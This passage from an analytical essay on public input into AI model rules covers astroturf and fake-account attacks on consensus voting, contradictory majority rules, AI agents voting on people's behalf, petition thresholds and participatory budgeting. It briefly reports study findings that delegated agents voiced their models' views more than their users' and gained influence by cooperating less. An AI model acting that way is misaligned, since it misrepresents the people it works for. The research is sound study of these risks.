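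Organisers also have to decide what a representative list is, and their choice can decide whether a small group finds anything on the list that it supports. Grossi describes two scoring rules. Under the first, each participant adds 1 to a list's score for the first statement on it that they support, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. The second counts how many participants support at least one statement on the list. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) aims for this kind of diversity when votes are missing or unreliable. Suppose 1,000 people fall into three camps of 800, 150 and 50, each supporting only its own statements, and the list has ten places. The first rule gives the largest camp nine places, the middle camp one and the smallest none, while the second guarantees every camp at least one.

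### Campaigns and fabricated people

Spam wastes participants' time. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* warns that junk such as a line of random letters can lead thousands of people to vote "pass" on it. If someone had added 1,000 junk statements to the 275 in the chatbot exercise, each real one would have received about 30 votes instead of 139. Organised campaigns are harder to deal with, because their contributions look like real opinions.

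The best-known case is from 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported. A campaign for repeal funded by the broadband industry accounted for about 8.5 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, and a college student in California who opposed repeal apparently submitted about 7.7 million. Most of the comments on both sides were therefore fake.

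American agencies have a partial defence against this. The law does not require them to weigh the number of comments, and Marcum and Paine (2026) explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the substance of the distinct arguments is what counts. In principle, a million copies of one argument count no more than a single copy. A process like Polis lacks this protection because votes decide which statements succeed.

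Comment totals still influence the public debate, and until recently they were very easy to inflate. On the federal comment site, a person who attached a file could enter how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, report that their own test raised one docket's total from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the option to enter a number in September 2026.

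Campaigns now use software with AI features. In 2025 more than 20,000 emails opposed a plan by Southern California's air quality agency to put fees on gas heaters. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced them to CiviClick, a company that sells an AI-powered advocacy platform. The agency asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had written. Three of the five who replied said they knew nothing about the emails. The agency's board rejected the plan 7 to 5.

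It is unclear how the campaign used AI, and five replies are too few to show what share of the emails were false. The emails may not have decided the vote. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and the consultant behind the campaign said that almost 40 local governments opposed the plan. But agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board, which usually gets a handful of comments on an item. Environmental and health groups have since called for an investigation, according to Canary Media.

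An organised campaign need not send many submissions. In the San Francisco Bay Area, an advocacy group paid a software company that uses AI, and at least 85 letters against a similar rule came from that company (Green, 2026, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*). In spring 2026 the regulator's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. The board adopted the delay in November, along with exemptions for low-income owners and difficult properties (Bay Area Air District, 2026, *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments*). It gave cost and installation problems as its reasons, and these may well have been enough without the letters.

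A non-profit working with Flock, a maker of licence-plate cameras, texted residents of Knoxville, Tennessee, and offered to help them write to officials. Sledge (2026) reports in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* that, according to one recipient, the AI tool supplied text only to people who said they supported the cameras. She wrote her own email attacking the campaign, and the county commission voted to cancel the Flock contract. If her account is right, this was a small case of agenda control, because the tool made one opinion much easier to submit than the other.

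AI-written contributions could narrow the range of views even when nobody intends to deceive. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on US federal regulations and asked language models to criticise proposed rules. Only 18–30% of the models' feedback matched points that people had made, and the models tended to be general where people cited evidence or their own experience. Most models agreed most often with government commenters (up to 68% of their claims) and least often with labour unions (as little as 26%). Giving the models personas did not fix this. The narrowing would presumably be smaller when people ask a chatbot to polish a view they already hold.

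The same data show what a process loses by excluding the public. About 30% of commenters brought specialised knowledge. When a comment matched a provision that an agency later changed, the agency adopted the comment's wording 11% of the time, rising to 26% for newly added provisions.

### How a small group of fake accounts can sink a popular statement

Group-aware consensus protects minorities by multiplying together each opinion group's estimated agreement with a statement, but this also lets someone lower a statement's score by inventing a minority. Suppose estimated agreement is 90% in one group and 80% in another, for a score of 0.72. If someone creates accounts that vote alike, and the software identifies them as a third group with 20% estimated agreement, the score falls to 0.144.

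The formula does not include the size of the fake group. Each estimate is (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes), so three disagreeing votes and no agreeing ones lower a group's estimate to 0.2. In a plain majority vote, the attacker would need far more accounts. If the real groups have 800 and 200 members who all vote, and 880 of them support the statement, the attacker would need more than 760 fake opponents to push support below half.

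For the full effect, the fake accounts must vote differently from everyone else on enough statements for the software to put them in a separate third group. A few dozen among 1,000 might instead be placed in the nearest real group. Thirty opponents added to the group of 200 would cut its support from 80% to about 70% and the score to 0.63, a smaller effect but still a large one for thirty accounts. The fake group can also agree with the statements it likes, so that they rise in the ranking as everything else falls. Organisers could ignore groups below a certain size, but that would also remove the protection for real minorities below that size.

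### What the defences cost

The 2023 organisers largely avoided fake accounts by recruiting participants through a survey company, but nobody else could take part. A process open to everyone needs other safeguards, and each of them keeps out some people the organisers would want to hear from.

Identity checks stop one person from running hundreds of accounts, but they also exclude people without documents and people who would rather not let an AI company link their name to their opinions on sex or politics. Checking afterwards is less intrusive but, as the five replies in Southern California suggest, doesn't work very well, because someone who ignores an email may still be real.

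The 2023 rule required participants to cast 30 votes before writing a statement. Casting them takes about five minutes, which puts off people who have little time or who came to say one thing. The rule would hardly slow down a script, and today's AI agents could cast the votes and then write a plausible statement.

Capping submissions per person can also do little to limit the total. A cap affects only the most prolific submitters, so the total can keep growing as more people submit. In the chatbot exercise, a limit of one statement each would still have allowed 1,002 statements, compared with the 1,127 that people wrote.

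Filters on length have a clearer bias. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studied comments on US AI policy and excluded those shorter than two pages, because earlier work had found that short comments rarely contain much substance. This removed 10,452 comments, about 80% of them from individuals. That was reasonable for the study, but an organiser who used the same filter would hear mainly from organisations.

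*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies should use AI to group near-identical comments, and count them as a sign of how much the public cares without treating each as separate evidence. This suits open submission, because an organiser can merge fifty copies of a statement and let the votes show its support. It works less well when software gives every sender a different text, which is one of CiviClick's selling points.

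| Defence | Whom it keeps out | How a campaign gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | People without documents or unwilling to give their names | Pays or recruits real people |
| Voting before submitting | People with little time | Automates the votes |
| Cap per person | People with several good ideas | Finds more submitters |
| Minimum length | Individuals, more than organisations | Generates longer text |
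| Merging near-duplicates | People whose small change to a common text matters | Rewrites every copy |

Requiring a deposit that submitters lose if moderators reject their statements would deter spammers, but also people with little money. An organiser will probably need to combine several light defences, and should report how many people each one turned away.

### Majorities that contradict one another

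A clean process with honest participants can still adopt rules that no model could follow together. Suppose three people vote on three statements:

| | Answer every lawful request | Questions about medication doses are lawful | Refuse questions about medication doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Voter 2 | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Voter 3 | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
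| Result | Adopted, 2 to 1 | Adopted, 2 to 1 | Adopted, 2 to 1 |

Each voter is consistent. Voter 2 believes that the law treats these questions as unlicensed medical consultations, and Voter 3 thinks that a model should refuse some lawful requests. Yet the majority has told the model both to answer dose questions and to refuse them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all statements alike can produce such contradictions even when every voter is consistent.

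A high threshold helps prevent contradictions. If more than two thirds of voters support each of three statements, fewer than a third reject each one, so at least one voter must accept all three. If every voter is consistent, the three statements therefore can't contradict one another. Ruling out a contradiction that takes n statements to produce requires a threshold above (n − 1)/n. The 2023 cut-off of 0.723 was stricter than it looks because it applied to the product of the two groups' agreement rates. If n statements contradict one another, consistent voters in each group can support them at an average rate of at most (n − 1)/n, so at least one of the statements scores no more than ((n − 1)/n)². That limit is 0.69 for six statements and 0.73 for seven, so, sampling error aside, consistent voters could not have adopted a contradiction made up of fewer than seven statements. But a high threshold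 also favours vague statements that hardly anyone would reject. And most conflicts between rules are not contradictions, since people can sincerely support both privacy and honesty without having thought of a case where the two conflict.

Somebody then has to repair the rules. In the example, dropping the first statement leaves a model that refuses dose questions and may refuse other lawful requests. Dropping the second leaves one that refuses dose questions but answers every other lawful request. Dropping the third leaves one that answers dose questions. A majority supported every rule in each version, so a developer could choose the version it preferred and truthfully say that the public had voted for all of its rules.

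Other repairs also give power to whoever makes them. If the organisers adopt statements one at a time and reject any that contradict those already adopted, the order determines which ones are rejected. If they write an exception, such as "answer every lawful request except questions about medication doses", they add a rule nobody voted on. If they leave the conflict in place, the outcome depends on the model and on whatever training examples the developer uses. Anthropic reports that in 2023 two people separately divided the public's statements into distinct ideas and settled their differences by consensus. Their work was careful, but the rules still depended on their judgement as well as the votes.

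Sending conflicts back to participants leaves the organisers with the least power, but it takes more time. The exercise produced 75 rules, which form 2,775 pairs. That is far too many for people to review, so someone would still have to choose which conflicts to ask about.

### Letting AI agents read and vote

AI agents could solve the lack of time that causes many of these problems. An agent can read 1,127 statements in minutes and vote on all of them on a person's behalf. Researchers tested versions of this idea in 2026.

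In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans divide a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways. In the first, the participant discussed the budget directly with four AI agents playing other people. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single model. Participants rated the agent process about as fair as taking part themselves.

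So people seem fairly willing to delegate, at least for a short exercise with little at stake. But no participant deliberated with another human, and the agents could only choose among four priorities that the researchers had written. In an earlier version with open-ended policies, the agents agreed so quickly that the discussions ended at the first opportunity.

The researchers also ran nearly 6,000 discussions with simulated people to see what gives an agent influence. Agents that wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later moved the final budget closer to their person's preferences. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those built on the other four models, and agents built on Mistral Large had less. If agents negotiated model rules, people who knew how to instruct an agent or could pay for a better one would have an advantage. Four in five participants in the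 main study were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that also write the options. Habermolt is a public website where an agent interviews its user and stores a profile, then joins discussions on its own. The agent writes an opinion for the user, can propose a statement if an important view seems to be missing, and ranks everyone's statements. The site had hosted 140 discussions when the paper was written.

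Opinions that the site's agents wrote from stored profiles were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the interview-based opinions, where 1 means identical, although only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were no more varied. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the models' own views instead of the users'. A menu written this way would have much the same weakness as OpenAI's exercise, in which a model supplied the range of opinion.

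When AI judges rated how well joint statements represented the agents, the site compared favourably with nine other ways of producing them. But its winning statements were short on specifics, averaging about 2 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on them. A single model told to be specific scored higher on this measure but lower on representation. Several of the public's 2023 rules were also short on specifics.

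Users could correct anything their agents did, and the site emailed them weekly inviting them to check. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The likelier reason seems to be that people who delegate to save time do not spend it on checking, though perhaps most were content.

Late statements are at less of a disadvantage in Habermolt than in Polis. When a new one arrives, the site places it in the middle of every agent's ranking until the agent next looks at it. This starts the statement in a neutral position, but in the meantime the ranking includes a judgement that no person or agent has made. Polis does something similar when it fills each gap in its table with the average vote. Grossi considers this questionable in a democratic process because it attributes to people attitudes they never agreed to, and voting agents would do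 so on a much larger scale.

Agents would make the numbers look much more precise. If each of the 1,002 participants in the chatbot exercise had used an agent to vote on all 1,127 statements, every statement would have received 1,002 votes, with a standard error of about 1.4 points at 70% agreement. But that standard error describes how well the votes measure the agents' guesses. If the agents shared a bias of 8 points in the same direction, the result would be about as far off as one from 34 human votes, and collecting more agent votes would not reduce the error. An organiser could measure the bias by asking each person to vote on 20 randomly chosen statements without seeing their agent's answers. That would yield about 20,000 comparisons and take each person a little over three minutes.

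## How well do signature thresholds work as a right to set the agenda?

Open submission makes every participant help separate useful statements from junk, while a signature threshold leaves that work to the proposer. Anyone can draft a proposal, but the institution has to act on it only if enough people sign.

### Replying, debating and voting

When a proposal gets enough signatures, the institution must reply to it, debate its subject or put it to a vote, depending on the rules. The reply has to be published and can be a refusal. A debate must be held in public, but the members may not have to decide anything. In a vote, the proposal becomes one of the options, in its author's words. Only the duty to hold a vote takes some control away from whoever sets the agenda, while the other two duties put pressure on them.

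In the earlier example of a caution scale from 0 to 10, the median voter wants 5, the current rule is at 9, and an organiser who controls the ballot can win with 1.5. If signers can add 5 to the ballot, it beats both 1.5 and 9. The possibility of a petition also restrains the organiser. Suppose that people who want 5 find running a campaign as unpleasant as living with a rule two points away from it. They will tolerate any proposal between 3 and 7, so the organiser can safely propose 3 but not 1.5. A higher threshold makes campaigns harder and widens that range. The calculation assumes that people in the middle are able to organise, which is often doubtful.

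### Four systems and their results

British citizens and UK residents can start a petition on the UK Parliament's website, and staff check it once five people support it. According to UK Parliament's *How petitions work*, the government replies at 10,000 signatures, and a committee of MPs considers the petition for a debate at 100,000. As of April 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Petitions*, the government had replied to 282 petitions in the current Parliament and owed replies to 20 more. MPs had debated 52 petitions, another 16 were waiting for a debate, and one had not been given a debate.

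*E-petitions to the UK Parliament from 2011 to 2019* covers 116,846 published petitions, of which only 180 reached 100,000 signatures. Staff rejected 56%, about half of those as duplicates. When the committee refused a debate, it was usually because MPs had recently discussed the subject.

Petition debates take place in Westminster Hall, a secondary chamber where MPs cannot vote on the petition's request, according to former committee chairs in the Hansard Society's *Do petitions work* (2025). Nearly 3 million people signed a petition against digital ID cards. The government replied that it would introduce a digital ID, and MPs debated the petition in December 2025 without a vote. Petitions can still have an effect. Catherine McKinnell, who chaired the committee before becoming a minister, said that water safety and suicide prevention were now in the school curriculum after bereaved parents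 campaigned for them.

The European Citizens' Initiative has much stricter requirements. Seven organisers from seven EU countries must register a proposal with the European Commission, which drafts EU law. They then have a year to collect a million signatures, including a minimum number in each of at least seven countries. The European Citizens' Initiative Forum (2026) counted 14 successful initiatives by February 2026, and the European Commission's *News* reports that organisers submitted another verified initiative in November. citizens-initiative.eu's *Ongoing ECIs* (2026) lists 128 registered initiatives.

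The Commission must examine a successful initiative and reply, but it can decline to propose a law. *15 years of the European Citizens' Initiative*, from the Polish research institute PISM, found that only two of the 12 initiatives answered by then had led to concrete changes in EU law. Friends of Europe's *European Citizens' Initiatives* points out that voters can remove a parliament that ignores them but not the Commission. The effects can also take years. In June 2026 the Commission published a roadmap for phasing out animal testing of chemicals, in response to an initiative that had stopped collecting signatures in 2022.

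The Commission also controls registration, which greatly weakens the right to petition because the Commission can stop an initiative before it starts. In 2014 it refused to register an initiative against a planned trade agreement with the United States. The organisers collected more than 3 million signatures anyway, outside the official system. A court overturned the refusal only in 2017, by which time the organisers no longer wanted to use the procedure.

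In Finland, a citizens' initiative needs 50,000 signatures within six months. Parliament must then consider it but may reject it, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Citizens' initiative*. The Council of Europe's *Finland* counted more than 1,000 initiatives in roughly the first six years, to about 2018, of which 37 qualified and one directly changed the law. That initiative introduced marriage equality for same-sex couples and had 166,851 signatures, which Finland.fi called the record.

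Madrid came closest to letting signers put an option on the ballot. On Decide Madrid, a city website launched in 2015, a proposal went to a public vote after 45 days of discussion if about 1% of residents over 16 supported it. People Powered's *Spotlight* puts the threshold at 26,000 supporters and calls the vote binding. But Framer Framed (2019) explains that Spain's constitution rules out binding referendums, so officials still analysed the legality, cost and feasibility of winning proposals.

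Residents had submitted almost 20,000 proposals by November 2017 (OECD, *Decide Madrid*). Two had succeeded, one for a single ticket covering all public transport and the other for a sustainability plan. Both won majorities, and the council approved them three months after the vote (GovLab, *Beyond Protest*). newDemocracy's *The City of Madrid Citizens Council* (2018) says the platform struggled to bring good proposals to a referendum. After a new government took office, people submitted far fewer proposals, and the city discarded 182 projects that residents had approved through the site's separate budgeting process (Democracy Technologies).

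| System and period | Threshold | Proposals | Qualified | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Parliament, 2011–19 | 100,000 | 116,846 published | 180 (0.15%) | Consider for debate |
| European Citizens' Initiative, 2012–2026 | 1 million | 128 registered | 15 (12%) | Reply |
| Finland, first six years | 50,000 | over 1,000 | 37 (under 4%) | Consider in parliament |
| Decide Madrid, to late 2017 | about 26,000 | almost 20,000 | 2 (0.01%) | Hold a public vote |

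The success rates aren't directly comparable, since registering a European initiative takes a team from seven countries and posting an idea in Madrid took a few minutes. The thresholds are easier to compare as shares of the population, at roughly 0.15% in the UK, 0.2% in the EU, 0.9% in Finland and 1% in Madrid. The UK and the EU, which require the fewest signers per head, also promise the least in return.

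### How signatures build up

Few petitions attract much support. *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2013) recorded the signatures on 19,789 UK petitions every hour for 18 months. Half had one signature, 0.7% reached 10,000 and 0.1% reached 100,000. Petitions that had 100,000 signatures after three months had gained an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours.

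They explain this with a simple growth model:

N(t+1) = N(t) × (1 + μ × r(t))

Here N(t) is the number of signatures after t hours, μ measures how readily the petition spreads, and r(t) is the site's outreach factor, which is the same for every petition and shrinks as a petition ages. After ten hours r is about 0.001, so a petition with 1,000 signatures and a μ of 1 gains about one signature an hour. Since each hour's growth multiplies the previous total, a small early advantage becomes a large one. *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street Website* (Hale, Margetts and Yasseri, 2013), an earlier study of more than 8,000 petitions, also found that first-day signatures helped to explain the final total.

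Yasseri and his colleagues conclude that a petition's fate is virtually set after 24 hours. This describes the average petition well, but there are exceptions. In UK Parliament data, the digital ID petition took eight weeks to reach 10,000 signatures and then only 19 days to reach 100,000. It opened when ministers were only reported to be considering the idea, and the government later announced the plan. A petition to make drivers report collisions with cats passed 100,000 ten days before it closed, and collected almost half of its 189,192 signatures after that. The Nomad Today reported that a Finnish initiative for a tax on flying had 7,000 signatures after five months and passed 50,000 two days before its deadline. Signatures seem to depend on attention, which usually comes at the launch because organisers ask their contacts to sign then.

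Some of the difference is due to the proposals themselves. *The Message or the Messenger* (2017) compared 59 successful petitions with 3,623 unsuccessful ones. Of the successful petitions, 68% gained more signatures on their second day than on their first, against 38% of the others. The study infers that successful petitions are more infectious, not just luckier. This is some evidence that thresholds pick out good ideas, although a well-run campaign could also produce a strong second day.

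### What the number decides

Even a very low threshold removes most junk petitions. Between 2011 and 2015, 39,899 of the 60,948 petitions published on the UK site got fewer than five signatures. The current site, launched in 2015, requires five supporters before staff check a petition, and only 37 published petitions fell short of five over the next four years. East Belgium, however, dropped a requirement of 100 signatures for its citizens' assembly.

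Raising the number further mainly limits how much work the institution takes on. Applying the percentages from Yasseri and colleagues to their 19,789 petitions gives the following:

| Threshold | Petitions reaching it in 18 months | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 990 | 55 |
| 1,000 | about 790 | 44 |
| 10,000 | about 140 | 8 |
| 100,000 | about 20 | 1 |

An institution could use these figures to choose a signature threshold that would produce as many proposals each month as it can handle. The estimate would only be approximate, because people respond to the target. In the same data, petitions rarely grew much after reaching 100,000 signatures, which suggests that some campaigns stopped collecting them once they reached the target.

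A high threshold mostly disadvantages people without an organisation. Suppose that 10 million people are eligible to sign and the threshold is 100,000. One proposal would have the support of 60% of them, but its author can reach only 50,000 people, so it gets at most 30,000 signatures. Another appeals to only 2%, but all 200,000 of them are on one organisation's mailing list, and half of them sign. Only the second proposal qualifies. At a threshold of 20,000 both could qualify, but so could many more proposals, and people would have to spend time on all of them. A threshold also ignores opponents, so a proposal can qualify even if nearly everyone outside the mailing list dislikes it. This is tolerable when qualifying leads to a vote, since opponents can then defeat the proposal. It is harder to justify when qualifying wins the signers a concession directly.

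Money probably matters too, but it isn't enough on its own, and an organised group can evidently succeed with little money. Nine of the first 14 successful European initiatives reported funding of at least €140,000, including two that reported about €2 million each. The other five reported less than €25,000, while one unsuccessful campaign reported more than €730,000.

Petition sites with signature thresholds still need moderation. On 25 June 2016, two days after the Brexit referendum, the UK site published 2,540 petitions and staff rejected 2,330, nearly all as duplicates. GovLab advised Madrid to use machine learning to reduce duplicates. Combining support behind one petition is sensible, because otherwise ten versions could each fall short of the threshold. But when a site rejects later versions, the first person to file picks the wording for everyone who agrees with the general idea.

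### Facebook's votes on its own rules

The closest precedent at a technology company is the system Facebook ran from 2009 to 2012. Facebook published proposed policy changes and gave users 30 days to comment. If at least 7,000 users commented, the change went to a vote of all users, according to *A Democracy called Facebook*. The result was binding if more than 30% of active users voted and advisory otherwise. Facebook did not apply the comment rule when it introduced the system.

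In the first vote, in 2009, participating users approved the new terms, but Facebook received far fewer than the roughly 60 million votes needed to make the result binding. IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that the company would lower the 30% turnout requirement, and quoted researchers who had called the exercise "democracy theatre".

The requirement was still 30% in June 2012, when Facebook had more than 900 million users, so a binding result needed over 270 million votes. Facebook got 342,632, of which about 297,883 (87%) were for keeping the existing policies. It treated the result as advisory and adopted its changes, according to its statement in Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. Facebook said it had made significant efforts to encourage voting, but Oxford Internet Institute's *Your voice your vote* argues that it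 notified only the roughly 2 million users who followed its governance page. If all of them had voted, turnout would have been about 0.2%.

In November 2012 Facebook proposed abolishing the votes, saying the trigger had "incentivized the quantity of comments over their quality" (quoted in Dash, *Facebook makes it official you have no say*, 2012). That complaint was reasonable, but Facebook could have fixed the problem by counting verified signatures on a specific proposal. In the final vote, 589,141 people opposed the plan and 79,731 supported it (ABC News, *Facebook Vote Ends, Along with Your Right to Vote on Facebook*, 2012). Turnout was again below 0.1% of users, so the company was free to go ahead.

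Under Facebook's system, users could force a vote very easily but had practically no chance of winning it. They could not write their own proposals, only force a vote between the company's text and the existing policy. In 2012 the company could also ignore the result.

### Petitions about model rules

People can already petition governments about AI. A European initiative registered in October 2026, which calls for a digital space for "sovereign AI governance", had 1,206 signatures after nine days. But it is addressed to the European Commission, which does not write developers' rules for their models. A developer that wanted to offer a similar right would have to decide who may sign, what the signatures trigger and how to check them.

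Allowing only account holders to sign would be simple, because the developer already has a list of them, but it would leave out people affected by a model they don't use, such as a teacher whose pupils rely on it for essays. It would also let the developer decide which accounts count as active. Letting all adults sign in the countries where the product is available would be fairer, but it would require another way to check identity.

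The number of signatures required matters as much as the group they come from. For a chatbot with 500 million users, the UK's threshold of 0.15% would mean 750,000 signatures and Madrid's 1% would mean 5 million. Facebook's 30% would mean 150 million votes. Even 750,000 is probably too many for a narrow question such as how a model should discuss fasting, so a developer would do better to start low and raise the threshold if it received too many petitions. It could also follow the European rule and require a minimum number of signatures in each of several countries, so that a campaign in one large market could not qualify alone.

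A developer could offer two thresholds. At the lower one, it would have to publish a reply with reasons by a fixed date. Someone outside the company should be able to send back an evasive reply. The UK committee did this with a reply about firework noise, and the department rewrote it. At the higher threshold, the proposal would appear in the next public vote, in the signers' wording, beside the developer's own rule. Participants could then choose "ask about medical conditions first" even if no employee had thought of it. This would take voters little time if only a few proposals qualified each year. Democracy Levels, a framework for assessing how much power AI organisations hand over, also includes automatic triggers of this kind.

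Checking signatures across countries is difficult even for governments. For European initiatives, signers in nine member states give their name, address and date of birth, while those in the other 18 give an identity number. As of February 2026, eight states had not enabled signing with an electronic ID. The organisers of an initiative about video games reported 1,448,270 signatures, but the Commission put the valid total at just over 1.29 million, so about 11% failed or went uncounted. The task is easier in Finland, where signers identify themselves electronically and a state agency checks the names against its records (Suomi.fi's *Supporting a citizens' initiative*).

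A developer has no population register, but it wouldn't need to check every signature. If 89% of signatures are valid, a random sample of 1,000 estimates that share with a standard error of about one percentage point, which is enough to settle all but the closest cases. The developer would need to collect enough information at signing for the checks to work, and an independent organisation should hold it so that the company cannot see who signed a complaint.

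## Who decides which proposals are feasible?

Officials can reject a proposal that has enough signatures if they decide that nobody could carry it out. Some feasibility screening is hard to avoid, because a ballot full of impossible proposals wastes voters' time. But the people who do the screening can also use it to remove proposals for other reasons.

Participatory budgeting provides unusually detailed data on who decides which proposals are feasible. Residents propose projects for their city, officials check them, and residents vote on which to fund from a fixed part of the budget. Porto Alegre in Brazil began the practice in 1989. Paris adopted it in 2014 and set aside €80 million for the 2025 round.

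### From idea to ballot in Paris

Anyone in Paris aged seven or over can submit an idea, according to the guide for proposers from Ville de Paris (2025). Ville de Paris' *Rapport relatif au budget participatif et son appropriation par les Parisiens* (2020), an audit by the city's own inspectorate, describes the later steps. Staff first check that each project serves the general interest, falls within the city's powers and counts as investment, which means building or buying something that lasts. District mayors review these decisions and can reject more projects or bring some back. Staff merge similar proposals, sometimes at a workshop with the people who made them. Technical departments then spend about two months judging feasibility and estimating costs. In each district, a committee of councillors and residents' representatives discusses the list, but the mayor makes the final decision.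 The town hall then rewrites the title and description of each remaining project for the ballot.

| City and edition | Submitted | On the ballot | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 2019 | 2,084 | 430 | 21% |
| Paris, 2024 | 1,389 | 235 | 17% |
| Paris, 2025 | 2,079 | 261 | 13% |
| Poznań, 2025 | 253 | 170 | 67% |

The figures for 2025 come from Ville de Paris' *Les lauréats 2025* (2025), and those for the 2024 ballot from its *11ème édition du Budget Participatif* (2025). In 2024, voters chose 121 of the 235 projects on the ballot and turned down the other 114. Officials and committees had already removed or merged 1,154 proposals.

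Mergers explain part of the drop. The 430 projects on the 2019 ballot came from 781 submissions, so about 1,300 proposals never reached the ballot in any form. Merging saves voters' time, but it can hide the original idea. In 2019, staff combined 21 proposals on cleanliness into one project, and only eight of the proposers took part. Residents later complained that excessive merging made them cast a single vote on very different projects, according to Ville de Paris' *Actualisation de la charte du Budget Participatif* (2022).

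### The grounds officials give

The city sent nearly 800 refusal messages after the first check in 2019, and the auditors counted some of the standard reasons in them. The city refused 144 proposals because they were not investment projects, 86 because they needed to be more precise, 77 because they involved running costs and 37 because they were outside its powers. It refused 143 because they proposed changes to streets for greenery, walking or cycling, which it was not accepting that year. A proposal could be refused for several reasons.

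None of these five reasons means the project was technically impossible. Paris builds cycle lanes and pays running costs, but not through this budget. Some criteria are also openly political. Since the 2023 round, projects may not conflict with the city's goals on ecology or solidarity.

The committee papers for one district, Ville de Paris' *Budget Participatif de Paris Centre* (2024), go through the projects one by one. Residents submitted 71 proposals, and staff ruled 48 ineligible. The technical departments rejected 7 of the remaining 23. One would have put greenery in a school playground on top of a swimming pool, where the floor can't bear much weight. Another would have put murals in a historic passage. The departments said the passage had too little space and that a mural would spoil its aesthetic unity, though residents could have judged the aesthetics themselves.

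The departments considered the other 16 feasible, but only 10 went on the ballot. Five were left off, and one was waiting for information. Two of the five were already planned or partly funded, and a third, for sensors to measure noise at night, needed a running budget. The last two, a ramp for a church and sunshades over a shopping street, involved "too many uncertainties". Yet a €500,000 contribution to restoring a church organ reached the ballot, although staff said it was difficult to specify what the money would pay for. Other authorities still had to approve the ramp and the sunshades, which may explain the difference, but voters could have weighed that risk too.

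### Do officials use technical grounds as a pretext?

Counting the stated reasons cannot show whether they were the real ones. A direct test would be to give engineers with no stake in the outcome a mixture of accepted and rejected proposals, without telling them the original decisions. If officials were using pretexts, the engineers would disagree with them most often about projects the mayor was known to oppose. The Paris evidence is much less direct than such a test would be.

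The audit shows that political priorities affect which projects reach the ballot. Some town halls told the auditors that they occasionally brought back a rejected project because the district supported its theme politically. In working-class neighbourhoods, the number of projects on the ballot rose from 22% of the number submitted in 2016 to 35% in 2019, while elsewhere it fell from 20% to 18%. The auditors connect this rise with the city's aim of including these neighbourhoods. But the city also helped residents there to prepare proposals, so the proposals may have improved.

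In other places the test leaves room for officials' preferences. Officials in the Polish city of Toruń check whether a project is legal, technically and financially feasible, and a rational use of public money, according to Miasto Toruń's *Budżet Obywatelski 2026* (2025). They rejected 53 projects and recommended 99. Whether a project is a rational use of public money is more or less what the vote is supposed to decide.

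Officials who can write their priorities into the feasibility criteria have little need for pretexts to reject proposals. Their control over the criteria is probably a more important problem than the use of pretexts, although it is also easier to see.

### What appeals and residents' committees change

In Poland, proposers can often appeal before the vote. Warsaw's rules (m.st. Warszawa) make appeals a formal stage. The Poznań total in the table, from Miasto Poznań's *Wyciąg z raportu ewaluacji Poznańskiego Budżetu Obywatelskiego 2025* (2025), is the number left after appeals. Skowronek's *Budżet obywatelski 2015* reports that a special commission for Kraków's 2015 budget considered 41 appeals in five days and upheld 8. The ballot had 467 projects, so the appeals added less than 2% to it.

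Appeals also depend on officials giving reasons. In another year Kraków rejected a record number of projects, and a regular proposer complained that officials had refused many of them without justification (Radio Kraków's *Budżet obywatelski województwa małopolskiego*).

The joint committees in Paris seem to have fairly little effect. They are only advisory, and members are supposed to get the feasibility results a week before they meet. Most town halls said their meetings lasted a little under three hours, and sixteen said they held an internal meeting beforehand.

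Other French cities involve residents before the technical study. At a one-day forum in Grenoble in 2018, 1,123 residents cut 101 proposals to 30. Officials then studied the 30, and 24 went on the ballot. The share of proposals that reached the ballot, 24%, is close to that in Paris, but residents removed 71 proposals and officials only 6. Officials also avoid estimating the cost of projects that few people want. But people who can spare a day for a forum have much more say than everyone else.

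### A model of shortlisting

A city may still have too many projects after removing the infeasible ones. Rey, Endriss and de Haan (2020), in *Shortlisting Rules and Incentives in an End-to-End Model for Participatory Budgeting*, study how to shorten the list. In their model, each person can think of only some of the possible projects and proposes some of those. A shortlisting rule selects from the proposals. Everyone then sees the whole shortlist and votes, and a second rule determines how the budget is spent.

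They compare three shortlisting rules. The nomination rule accepts everything. The equal-representation rule tries to include something from everyone. If n people take part, and m of a person's proposals are on the shortlist, that person contributes

1 + 1/n + 1/n² + … + 1/nᵐ

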